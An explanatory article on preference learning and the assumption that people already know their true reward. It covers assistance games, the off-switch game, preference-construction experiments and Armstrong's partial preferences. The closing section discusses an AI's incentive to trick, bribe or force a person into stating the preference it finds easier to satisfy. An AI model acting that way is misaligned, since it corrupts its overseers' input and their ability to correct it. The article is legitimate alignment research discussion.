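# When it is safe for an AI to assume that people already know what they want

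## What does it mean to assume that people already know what they want?

Preference learning is the area of AI research that tries to get machines to act on what a person wants when nobody can write those wants down in full. The machine has to infer them from evidence, such as the choices people make and the answers they give. Many preference learning methods model the person as already knowing completely what they want, so the AI only has to learn it from them. This is the known-reward assumption. It is easy to miss because it seems like common sense in simple cases, such as assuming that a customer who orders tea wants tea.

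In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gave an example of where the assumption might lead. An AI asks a person what they really want, and the person answers "Money". The AI asks whether they are sure, and the person says yes.

Armstrong set out two hypotheses about what people are like, and what the AI should conclude from a person's answer depends on which one it assumes. Under the first, the person knows their own true reward function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by everything they care about. Their answer is then close to conclusive, because they had all the facts and added nothing when given the chance. Armstrong judged that under most versions of this hypothesis, the AI becomes a money-maximiser and the result is a disaster. Under the second, the person has a collection of partial models of the world,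 with clear preferences inside each one (partial preferences), and a word like "money" has a firm meaning for them only in ordinary situations. They have no finished reward function to report, so some process has to construct one. An AI that assumed this would keep probing, perhaps by asking about a life with plenty of money, nothing to buy with it and everyone's contempt. Armstrong allowed that the construction could still fail, but thought the AI would at least investigate further.

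He concluded that the assumption is harmless in many circumstances and disastrous when pushed to the extreme. The post is a few paragraphs long and contains no theorem or experiment, so evidence for or against the claim has to come from other people's work. The post also mixes the psychological question of whether people know their true reward with the question of whether optimising a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, and the two need different kinds of evidence.

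### Reward functions and how an AI learns one

A reward function assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. The true reward, if one exists, would capture everything the human cares about. An AI actually optimises a proxy reward, an approximation that developers build from human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it does not preserve the true reward's ranking of outcomes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

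Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that strong optimisation can remain useful, become useless or do harm, depending on how the measure's errors are distributed.

In Armstrong's example, money is a decent proxy of this sort, because most people are better off with more of it most of the time.

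One way to get a better proxy is to learn it from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that observed behaviour would serve, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Behaviour alone can't determine the reward function because, as Lawrence Chan points out in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, an observer can explain any behaviour as the rational pursuit of a preference, as pure bias, or as a mixture of the two. So every such method needs a human model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. Under the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which means that people mostly choose well and make mistakes more often when little is at stake.

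That model includes the known-reward assumption. A person whose choices track the value of her options must already know, in some sense, what they are worth to her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly that inferring a reward this way requires the observed person to know the values of her actions at least well enough to select the best ones.

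### The assistance game

The assumption is most explicit in the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. They saw two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first, which is easy to fix, is that an AI that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The second is more serious. The method treats the human as unaware of being watched, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

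Their remedy was to put both parties in one game, with a human H and a robot R, where "robot" stands for any AI. The game consists of:

- *S*, the set of states the world can be in;
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the AI;
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the players take actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ;
- Θ, the set of possible values of a fixed parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants and which only the human observes;
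- *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward, a single number that counts for both players;
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come, known to both players;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes reward count for less the later it arrives.

The game begins with a random draw of *s*₀ and θ from *P*₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. They receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the game moves to the next state. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ).

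The words "only the human observes" introduce the known-reward assumption before the first move. For them to hold, θ must exist, it must stay the same throughout, and the human must see all of it at once, including what it implies for situations she has never met. Nothing that happens during play can therefore teach her anything about her own wants. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found it strange that both players should know *P*₀, the distribution over different θs, since the human would seem to have just one. The reviewer suggested reading *P*₀ as the AI's prior belief.

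Researchers still define the game this way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) specifies that, "critically", the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the AI can't alter it. Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, writes more guardedly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the human knows the payoff function "in the basic version", and he lists as one extension the case where humans don't know their own preferences.

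Dylan Hadfield-Menell was asked on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI risk, how realistic it is to assume that the human observes θ. He replied that, like all models, this one is "wrong but perhaps useful", and that how wrong it is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be fixed, but it is no longer reasonable to say that the person observes it at the start. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour become more plausible, but θ is not fixed. The basic game needs θ to be both fixed and observed by the human at the start.

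### What the assumption buys

This form is attractive because helpful behavior follows from the shared reward, without anyone programming it in. The 2016 paper shows this for teaching with a toy example in which a human and an AI make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two items in any combination. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

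A human with θ = 0.49 values staples very slightly more. Acting for herself alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an AI that expects people to act for themselves would infer from two staples that θ is somewhere below 0.5, and would produce 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the AI takes that to mean she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on what she makes herself and gains 4.1 on what the AI makes. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. To follow it, she must know her own θ well enough to tell 0.44 from 0.45.

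Asking questions becomes rational for a similar reason. The AI's payoff depends on θ, which it cannot observe, so an answer is useful whenever it might change what the AI does next.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines an AI's incentive to defer to a human. The AI can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Say the AI gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The extra 4 comes entirely from her knowing which it is. According to the paper, the AI has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about her preferences and assumes that she acts on them effectively. If she knows no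 more about what she wants than the AI does, that assumption is weaker and gives the AI less reason to defer.

The assumption also makes the game solvable. When two players each hold private information, each has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible. In the assistance game the only private information is θ, which the human received at the start. The game can therefore be solved by imagining a single coordinator who sees whatever both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the AI an action and the human a conditional instruction. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two cooks, in which the human is told to take bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. What she picks up is evidence about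 θ, so the coordinator uses it to update the probability of each recipe.

This turns the game into a standard planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden part is θ, and the best policies depend only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ.

The planning problem is still large. Each cook has four options (bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing), so with two recipes the coordinator chooses among 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of instructions, and with ten recipes among more than four million. Malik and colleagues reduce this number to the AI's own four actions. Because the human has full information, their algorithm can directly compute her best response to the AI's plan for each θ. The method works even if she makes mistakes, provided they depend in a known way on the true value of her options.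 This relaxes the assumption that she is rational, but the method still assumes that she knows what she wants.

The AI has much more to keep track of if the human doesn't already know the reward. Chan worked on a version in which the human is still learning, and recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the AI needed a probability distribution over the human's own probability distribution over rewards. Existing solvers performed badly, so the team trained a neural network on simulated cases instead. The known-reward assumption can therefore be defended as a simplification that made the first theorems possible.

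### Three ways the assumption can fail

**People may know what they want and be unable to say it.** The assistance game was designed for this case. The human in *The Off-Switch Game* acts on a utility function that she cannot write down correctly, and the cook cannot simply name the recipe. The formal assumption still holds because the human observes θ, but the stronger everyday belief that it is enough to ask is false. If the person in Armstrong's dialogue is like this, "money" was a bad summary of a complete set of wants, and an AI could correct it by continuing to watch what the person does instead of treating the answer as final.

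**People may not yet know what they want but be able to find out.** Few people can tell whether they like durian before tasting it. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk. A robot that assumes each arrangement is a considered choice will learn the wrong preferences. In their model, the human has a true reward but discovers it only by experiencing the results of what she or the robot tries.

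Some evidence of how common this is in ordinary life comes from shopping. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) put 25 people through a simulated search for a sweater and asked about ten features, including price, neckline and material. Participants could answer directly, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. None answered all ten questions directly. They went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation. The study was small, and nothing real was at stake for the participants. It also can't show whether the examples uncovered an existing preference or helped to produce a new one.

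**There may be no settled fact about what someone wants until they form a preference.** Psychologists have argued this since the 1970s, largely because of preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. Slovic reviews the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one study, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Asked to choose, they split about evenly. Asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. An AI that learned from these gamblers' choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices.

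Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches "as they are", like people who know their values the way they know the multiplication table. The known-reward assumption is that people are like this. The second calls pitches as he sees them, so he may misjudge what the pitch really was. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them, and Slovic thinks the research fits him best, though not in every case. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so practice can apparently settle a preference, at least for small gambles.

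If people construct preferences while answering, the way an AI asks affects the preferences it measures. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this point to dealings between people and AI systems in general. It matters beyond assistance games because developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and a model learns to predict their judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference to report. They suggest that some ratings express no attitude at all, and that others express one the rater formed while answering. They accept the assumption as a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort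 those views. These conditions plausibly hold when raters pick the clearly better of two answers, but often don't when they judge whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

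## What do people have if not a complete set of preferences?

According to Armstrong, people have a large stock of partial preferences, such as "I wish I were rich" or not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. A person rarely has more than one in mind, and often has none, but a friend's question or something on television can bring up others. Armstrong spent much of 2019 trying to define them exactly.

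### A definition, and someone on her way home

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong builds a partial preference out of four parts:

- a mental model with a few variables, which he calls properties, each with its own range of possible values;
- sets of states, each of which fixes some of the properties and leaves the others open;
- a grounding map *g*, which takes a set of states and returns the set of possible worlds that fit it;
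- a judgement *J*, which compares two sets of states and returns a number.

If *J*(*A*, *B*) is positive, the person thinks *A* is better than *B*. Its size is the weight of the preference, which Armstrong admits is hard to define. Swapping the two sets flips the sign, so *J*(*B*, *A*) = −*J*(*A*, *B*). The person must have a judgement about at least one pair of sets, but may have none about any other.

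Suppose a woman is deciding whether to walk or run home, a case Armstrong uses in *Partial preferences and models*. A friend is coming to visit. Her mental model has three properties: her pace (walk or run), her arrival (on time or late) and her tiredness (low or high). She pictures two sets of states:

- *A*: pace = run, arrival = on time, tiredness open;
- *B*: pace = walk, arrival = late, tiredness open.

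She mildly prefers to run, so let *J*(*A*, *B*) = 2 and *J*(*B*, *A*) = −2. She never considered running home and still arriving late, so *J* has no value for it. The grounding map then connects her picture to reality by taking *A* to *g*(*A*), the set of all possible worlds in which she runs and gets home on time.

That set is enormous, because its worlds differ in everything her model leaves out. *Partial preferences and models* handles this by splitting a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't. Write *y*⁺ for running home on time, *y*⁻ for walking home late, and *z* for the state of everything else. Her preference is then that (*y*⁺, *z*) is better than (*y*⁻, *z*) for every *z* in some set *Z*. Armstrong's examples of background variables include the GDP of Sweden, the number of deaths from malaria and the distance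 from Earth to the space probe Voyager 2. None of these affects her choice as long as its value stays within a reasonable range, but if Voyager 2 were about to hit her, her pace would depend on things other than her friend.

*Z* holds the person's unstated expectations about the world. Armstrong notes that these are incomplete and often wrong, but that this is mostly harmless. For example, she might think malaria kills thousands of people when it kills millions, and her choice would be the same. Partial preferences are reliable in familiar situations because the background stays within the range she takes for granted, and nothing she left out would reverse her judgement. Outside that range she has made no judgement, so an AI that applies her preference to every world in *g*(*A*) is adding its own opinion about worlds she never considered.

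Armstrong later marked this version obsolete. It compares only two kinds of world at a time, so it can't express "the more people there are, the better". His second attempt, a general ordering of worlds, could express that but allowed too many strange structures. In *Toy model piece #4*, he settled on a rule that turns a better world into a worse one by changing only the thing the preference is about. For "I prefer a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin", the rule replaces the ice cream with the kick. For "more people is better", it removes one person. Applying the second rule repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, each with one person fewer than the last, and the preference ranks the worlds along that chain.

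He then considers three starting points: an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars. "One more person is better" makes sense in each. But the village stops being a village long before it has a trillion inhabitants, so nobody can neatly separate "how many people" from "everything else" across all possible worlds. "Other things being equal" has a clear meaning for a small change to a given world, but may have none for a large one. The preference also doesn't compare worlds reached from one starting point with worlds reached from another.

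One commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* doubted the whole approach. Someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that swapping the options flips the sign. Armstrong replied that the preference is conditional, for instance on what the person has eaten lately. The commenter granted that this helps, but worried that if such a simple case needs a repair, other cases will need repairs that nobody notices. The commenter also suspected that nothing in the mind is a preference, and that the word just describes a pattern in what people do. Armstrong treats locating preferences in mental models as an assumption that people choose to make, not as a discovery.

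### When one word stands for several things

The definition assumes that the properties in someone's head correspond to things in the world. Under Armstrong's empirical test, a mental variable stands for a feature of the world to the extent that the two vary together across a stated range of environments. In a narrow range, one variable can stand for several features at once. He imagines an image classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs. It is pointless to ask whether the classifier detects cats or blackness, because the two always appear together in those pictures. The question would become meaningful if the range included even one white cat.

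"Money", the answer in Armstrong's dialogue, behaves like the classifier's output. In ordinary life, more money usually brings security, respect and a wider choice of what to do. Armstrong calls such a cluster a web of connotations. Someone who says she wants money doesn't need to work out which of these she wants, because a pay rise will bring some of each. But a rich prisoner has money and almost no choice. "More money is better" doesn't settle whether his life is better than that of a free but poorer person, and she may never have compared them.

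Sometimes a word becomes hard to apply while the ideas clustered around it still make sense. Armstrong gives the example of a preference for "natural" products, which would be hard to interpret in a world where technology had changed everything people eat. The connotations of "natural", such as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, would still make sense there. An AI could serve those, but whether it should depends on the person's reasons. Some people who oppose artificial genetic modification would accept selective breeding that produced the same plant, while others object to such tampering by any method.

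In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described the problem more generally. When the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, he calls this "model splintering", and he calls the work of carrying them over to that situation "concept extrapolation". Some concepts have one obvious successor. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity but was clearly continuous with the earlier one. But the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, one in the physics of energy and entropy and another in the study of how hot or cold a person feels.

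Armstrong also described a toy case in which an AI's training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI earns reward for the happy ones. It then learns to change the writing, so it can produce a miserable face with "happy" across it, and nothing in the training data determines whether that deserves a reward. His group's approach is to have the AI notice that the expression and the word no longer go together, and propose several versions of what the reward might have meant. He adds that even the number of versions depends on human judgement. People see a face and a caption, but any curve or patch of colour that went along with the label in training would fit the rewards just as well.

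A person may not be able to settle such questions by imagining herself in the unfamiliar situation. Armstrong considers a rich man who says that if he were poor he would save rather than spend, when in fact he would spend. If the man also says that he would ask his personal accountant for advice, Armstrong thinks an AI can safely ignore that, because it is a factual mistake. It is harder to choose between the man's present view that he would save and the preference for spending that he would have if he were poor. The first is a view he really holds now, but it concerns a life in which he would no longer hold it. The second is a preference he doesn't have and may never have, and it could depend on whether he lost his money through medical bills, alcoholism or one bad investment. If an AI had any influence over how he became poor, it would also influence the preference it was trying to learn.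 Armstrong doesn't choose between the two. He hopes that a good method would reach an acceptable result from either, and suggests avoiding futures in which nobody can tell what people's preferences would amount to.

### Evidence that asking can create a preference

Armstrong's definition doesn't settle whether a judgement existed before somebody asked for it. When a reader asked about this, he replied that a new question does "a bit of both", partly revealing a preference and partly forcing a choice. He expects wording and timing to affect people's answers more when a question is unfamiliar, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, than when it is an everyday one, though he doesn't expect answers to unfamiliar questions to be random.

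Thirty years after Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published their 1973 study of gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested how far an obviously meaningless number could change the price people put on something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could commit them to a purchase, so it was in their interest to be honest.

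Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the trackball (a kind of computer mouse), the averages were $26 and $9. The social security number had a statistically significant effect on the offers for every product. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

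Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices and no exact figure. A student whose number ends in 25 might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Both ranges include $25, so neither determines whether she would buy at that price. If she says yes to the ordinary bottle, she will also say yes to the rare one, and any prices she names afterwards will be above $25 and in the right order. Her answers are then as consistent as those of someone who knew all along what wine was worth to her, so an AI that saw only her later choices could not tell the two apart.

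To rule out the possibility that the students didn't know enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people can sample before they decide. They played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Over nine rounds with real money, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the scream for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for an average of about 60 cents, the 10-cent group about 40, and the group given no figure about 44. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the noise did not reduce the effect of the initial figure.

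Attempts to repeat the shopping result have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), used the same procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Other researchers, including Simonson and Drolet (2004) and Bergman and colleagues (2010), found that random numbers changed what buyers would pay. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The Robustness of Anchoring Effects on Preferential Judgments* (2019), contrast this mixed record with research on factual questions, where a replication across 36 samples found that arbitrary numbers swayed people's estimates even more than in the original work. The threefold difference in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how easily people's valuations move in general.

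Even a weaker effect would be a problem for an AI that needs numbers. In Armstrong's notation, the students had a stable sign for *J* but an unstable weight. They knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball, but a random number could influence how much the keyboard was worth to them. A reward function needs the weights too, because without them the AI can't decide how much of one good thing to give up for another. The sign isn't always stable either. The Las Vegas bets offered a choice between a better chance of winning and a bigger prize, and people's ranking of them reversed. People's rankings are probably most stable when one option is plainly a better version of the other.

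Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. If that is right, people sometimes lack even a basic like or dislike until something gives them one.

### Is there a true reward to find?

People who write about this problem often describe a gap between partial and true preferences. The phrase suggests that true preferences exist and that partial ones fall short of them. Researchers disagree about whether that is so, and whether there is a gap, and how large it is, depends on who is right.

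The most natural reading is that everyone has a true reward but knows only parts of it, so more evidence should reveal more of it. This view is compatible with the experiments above, since an arbitrary number could distort what people report without changing what they want. Behaviour alone can't reveal the true reward, but a defender can reply that this limits what outsiders can infer and doesn't show that the reward doesn't exist. Evolution and the workings of the brain provide further clues. One participant in an online discussion argued more generally that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. But this shows only that alignment needs some standard of success. A hidden reward function would be one such standard, and each of the remaining positions proposes a different one.

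Armstrong thinks people have to construct the true reward. He told AXRP that there isn't "a true essence of human value out there" for an AI to reach, so he concludes that theory can neither guarantee success nor rule it out. His preferred example is the progression from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase didn't intend that result, but he regards it as a successful extension of what they valued.

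On this view, the gap is work that nobody has done yet, and two careful people could do it differently and end up with different reward functions. Armstrong accepts that. He wants an adequate result and hopes that any reasonable procedure will avoid disaster, partly because the preferences that go into it include strong, general ones such as not killing everyone. The useful question about such a result is whether it overrides something people care about strongly, since it would make little sense to ask how far it is from the truth.

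Armstrong proposed that standard machine learning could extend a partial preference to all possible worlds. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI alignment, doubted that anyone knows how to do this. Dai said that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to extend that preference, because he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. People approach such questions by doing philosophy, and Dai suggested that if researchers better understood what that involves, they might be able to teach it to an AI.

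Armstrong answered that the difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, where the method works out what words like "conscious" refer to from their webs of connotations. He also agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. Moving the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it smaller. When the question is about money, an AI can describe a rich but friendless life, and the person will probably know at once that she doesn't want it. But if it describes a strange computer and asks whether anyone inside is happy, she may have no useful reaction, because connotations that formed around humans and animals could support either answer.

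Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea of a fixed target. In *Goodhart*, Steiner starts from the fact that humans are physical systems made of atoms, which don't have preferences. An observer finds preferences only after choosing a way to model the person and her surroundings, and different models will contain different preferences. Steiner favors models that predict a lot for their size. In such a model, someone who has only ever had one banana can still count as wanting two, if assuming so helps explain her behavior. And since people have views about how others should understand them, the AI should learn how they want it to model them.

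If preferences exist only relative to a model, there is no single gap to measure, only differences between one model's account of a person and another's. Steiner sees an advantage in this, because if each person had one exact set of true values, an AI would have to hit an almost impossibly small target and alignment would look hopeless. However, the view makes it harder to say what counts as failure. Steiner concedes that when true values are replaced with preferences drawn from good models, it is hard to capture some of what people would call bad behaviour. A critic replied that proxies are dangerous even when there is a right answer, so removing it could well make matters worse.

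*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should model the values behind people's preferences, such as honesty, beauty or health. A preference, as economists use the word, only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reason, and without the reason an AI can't predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. Values like these are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, unlike "thin" ones such as "better". To judge whether an action was helpful to someone, for example, you have to work out what that person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

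Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a human decision in three steps. First, the person evaluates her options separately under each value that applies. Then she weighs the results against each other, as far as she can in that context. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. The second step may fail. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

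This kind of incompleteness differs from Armstrong's. The woman on her way home hadn't thought about most of the world, and more thought might fill in what was missing, but the would-be emigrant may have thought of everything and still have no ranking. If so, an AI that tries to work out her true preferences from her partial ones will invent a preference for her. Armstrong has a partial defence. He knows that human preferences are far from being a utility function, and aims for one because it is more likely to stay stable if an AI modifies itself. He also thinks that values rarely conflict so completely that no compromise will work. But a compromise requires a rate for trading one value against the other, which the emigrant lacks.

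Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. For AI systems with a wider role, they propose alignment with standards for that role, such as what makes a good assistant, instead of with a person's preferences. The people affected would agree on those standards. Li writes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) that alignment strategies still tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, while philosophers increasingly question whether they are.

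## How does the assumption change what an AI asks and when it stops asking?

A short calculation shows what drives Armstrong's dialogue about money. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Two AIs ask a person what she wants. She answers "Money", and confirms it when they check. Before asking, both AIs gave a probability of 0.2 to her wanting only money and 0.8 to her wanting other things as well. Both expect someone who wants only money to say "Money" twice with probability 0.95, but they disagree about someone who also wants other things. The trusting AI assumes that people know their true reward, so such a person would nearly always mention the other things, and would say "Money" twice with probability only 0.01. The wary AI assumes that people answer from a partial model, and gives this a probability of 0.6.

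By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants only money is now

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *q*),

where *q* is 0.01 for the trusting AI and 0.6 for the wary one. Say that turning into a money-maximiser is worth +1 if she wants nothing else, and that doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Trusting AI | Wary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she wants only money | 96% | 28% |
| Expected value of acting if a mistake costs 10 | +0.56 | −6.9 |
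| Expected value of acting if a mistake costs 100 | −3.1 | −71 |

If the penalty for a mistake is 10, the trusting AI goes ahead, while the wary one holds back and has reason to keep asking. If people really do answer as the wary AI assumes, the trusting AI expects to gain 0.56 but loses 6.9 on average.

If the loss from a mistake is 100, even the trusting AI should hold back, because it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure. But if it gives a third "yes" the same weight as each of the first two answers, it becomes 99.6 per cent sure and goes ahead. Someone answering from a partial model would probably say yes a third time, since the question brings the same picture to mind.

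The table compares acting with doing nothing, but either AI could also ask another question. The trusting AI still sees a 4 per cent chance of a mistake that would lose 10, so a question certain to settle the matter would be worth up to 0.40 to it. It would ask such a question if asking had no downside. For Armstrong's disaster to happen, the AI must also believe that asking more would have too large a downside or that it would learn nothing new. The known-reward assumption encourages the second belief, because if she knows everything about what she wants and has answered twice, asking whether she would like to be rich and despised seems redundant.

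Both AIs assume that there is a fact about whether she wants only money, which the assistance game calls θ. They differ only in *q*. Armstrong's argument conflated two claims, that people have a true reward and that their answers report it reliably. Only the second accounts for the difference between the AIs. A person could have a definite θ and still answer carelessly, and an AI that allowed for this would keep asking.

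### Can a better human model fix the problem?

A defender of assistance games can therefore keep θ and change the human model, which doesn't have to treat people as more rational than they are. One commenter on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality is mostly fine as long as the AI knows exactly how the human is irrational. The game's inventors knew about the difficulty too. In 2016 an online participant who had spoken with Hadfield-Menell reported that Hadfield-Menell was planning work on AIs that weigh hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together.

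Armstrong replied in 2020, in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, that choosing the human model, which he calls a bridging law, is almost the entire problem. The assistance game's usual bridging law is that the human knows her true reward function and is rational apart from some noise. Armstrong thinks a true one would say that she has an imperfect impression of her reward function and is biased, but he calls that "massively underdefined". It doesn't specify how her impression is imperfect, which biases she has, or what counts as her, as opposed to the person who exists after the AI has operated on her brain.

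His example of what a bridging law must handle is a diner who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, comes back and recommends the place to friends. Normally this is good evidence that she likes hot pot. It is very little evidence if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks there. The evidence is also weaker if the owner is her boss, her probation officer or her child, though for different reasons in each case. People make these allowances without effort, but somebody has to get the AI to make them.

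Researchers are a long way from a human model of this quality. Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the field mostly assumes people act optimally or depart from the optimum in one of two simple random ways, whereas the relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex. Even in the money example, somebody has to supply the 0.6, and the right figure would change with the person, the wording and the occasion. The defence is correct that nothing in the assistance game requires the trusting AI, but designers still have to supply an accurate human model, a job they had hoped the game would do for them.

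### Could an AI steer the answers it receives?

So far both AIs have only listened, but an AI that acts while it learns might also influence what people tell it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argued that an AI's present values can conflict with learning new ones, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning. In one of his recurring examples, an AI will make either cake or death. It considers each equally likely to be good and waits for a human to say which is. If death is easier to produce and the AI's rule is to believe whatever the human says, it gains by tricking, bribing or forcing her to say "death".

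Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) applied the argument to assistance games, and several researchers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". In the usual model, the person's preferences exist before the AI does anything, and her words are evidence of them. If the AI wrongly believes that her words always match her preferences, it also believes that it can't change her words, so it has no reason to try. Christiano thought manipulation would appear only if designers wrote the updating rule by hand, as in the cake example, or let the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions.

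Jessica Taylor, another researcher, gave a numerical example in which an AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth +5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. They report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have tried it. Giving them heroin straight away has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. Their answer would be equally informative if the AI only asked, so the AI doesn't give them heroin.

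The same numbers show why a Bayesian AI can't plan to bias its own beliefs. If she says she likes heroin, the probability that she does rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and if she says she doesn't, it falls to 14 per cent. There is a 44 per cent chance that she will say yes, so the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is still 40 per cent. However the AI gathers its information, its average future belief equals its present belief, a principle called conservation of expected evidence.

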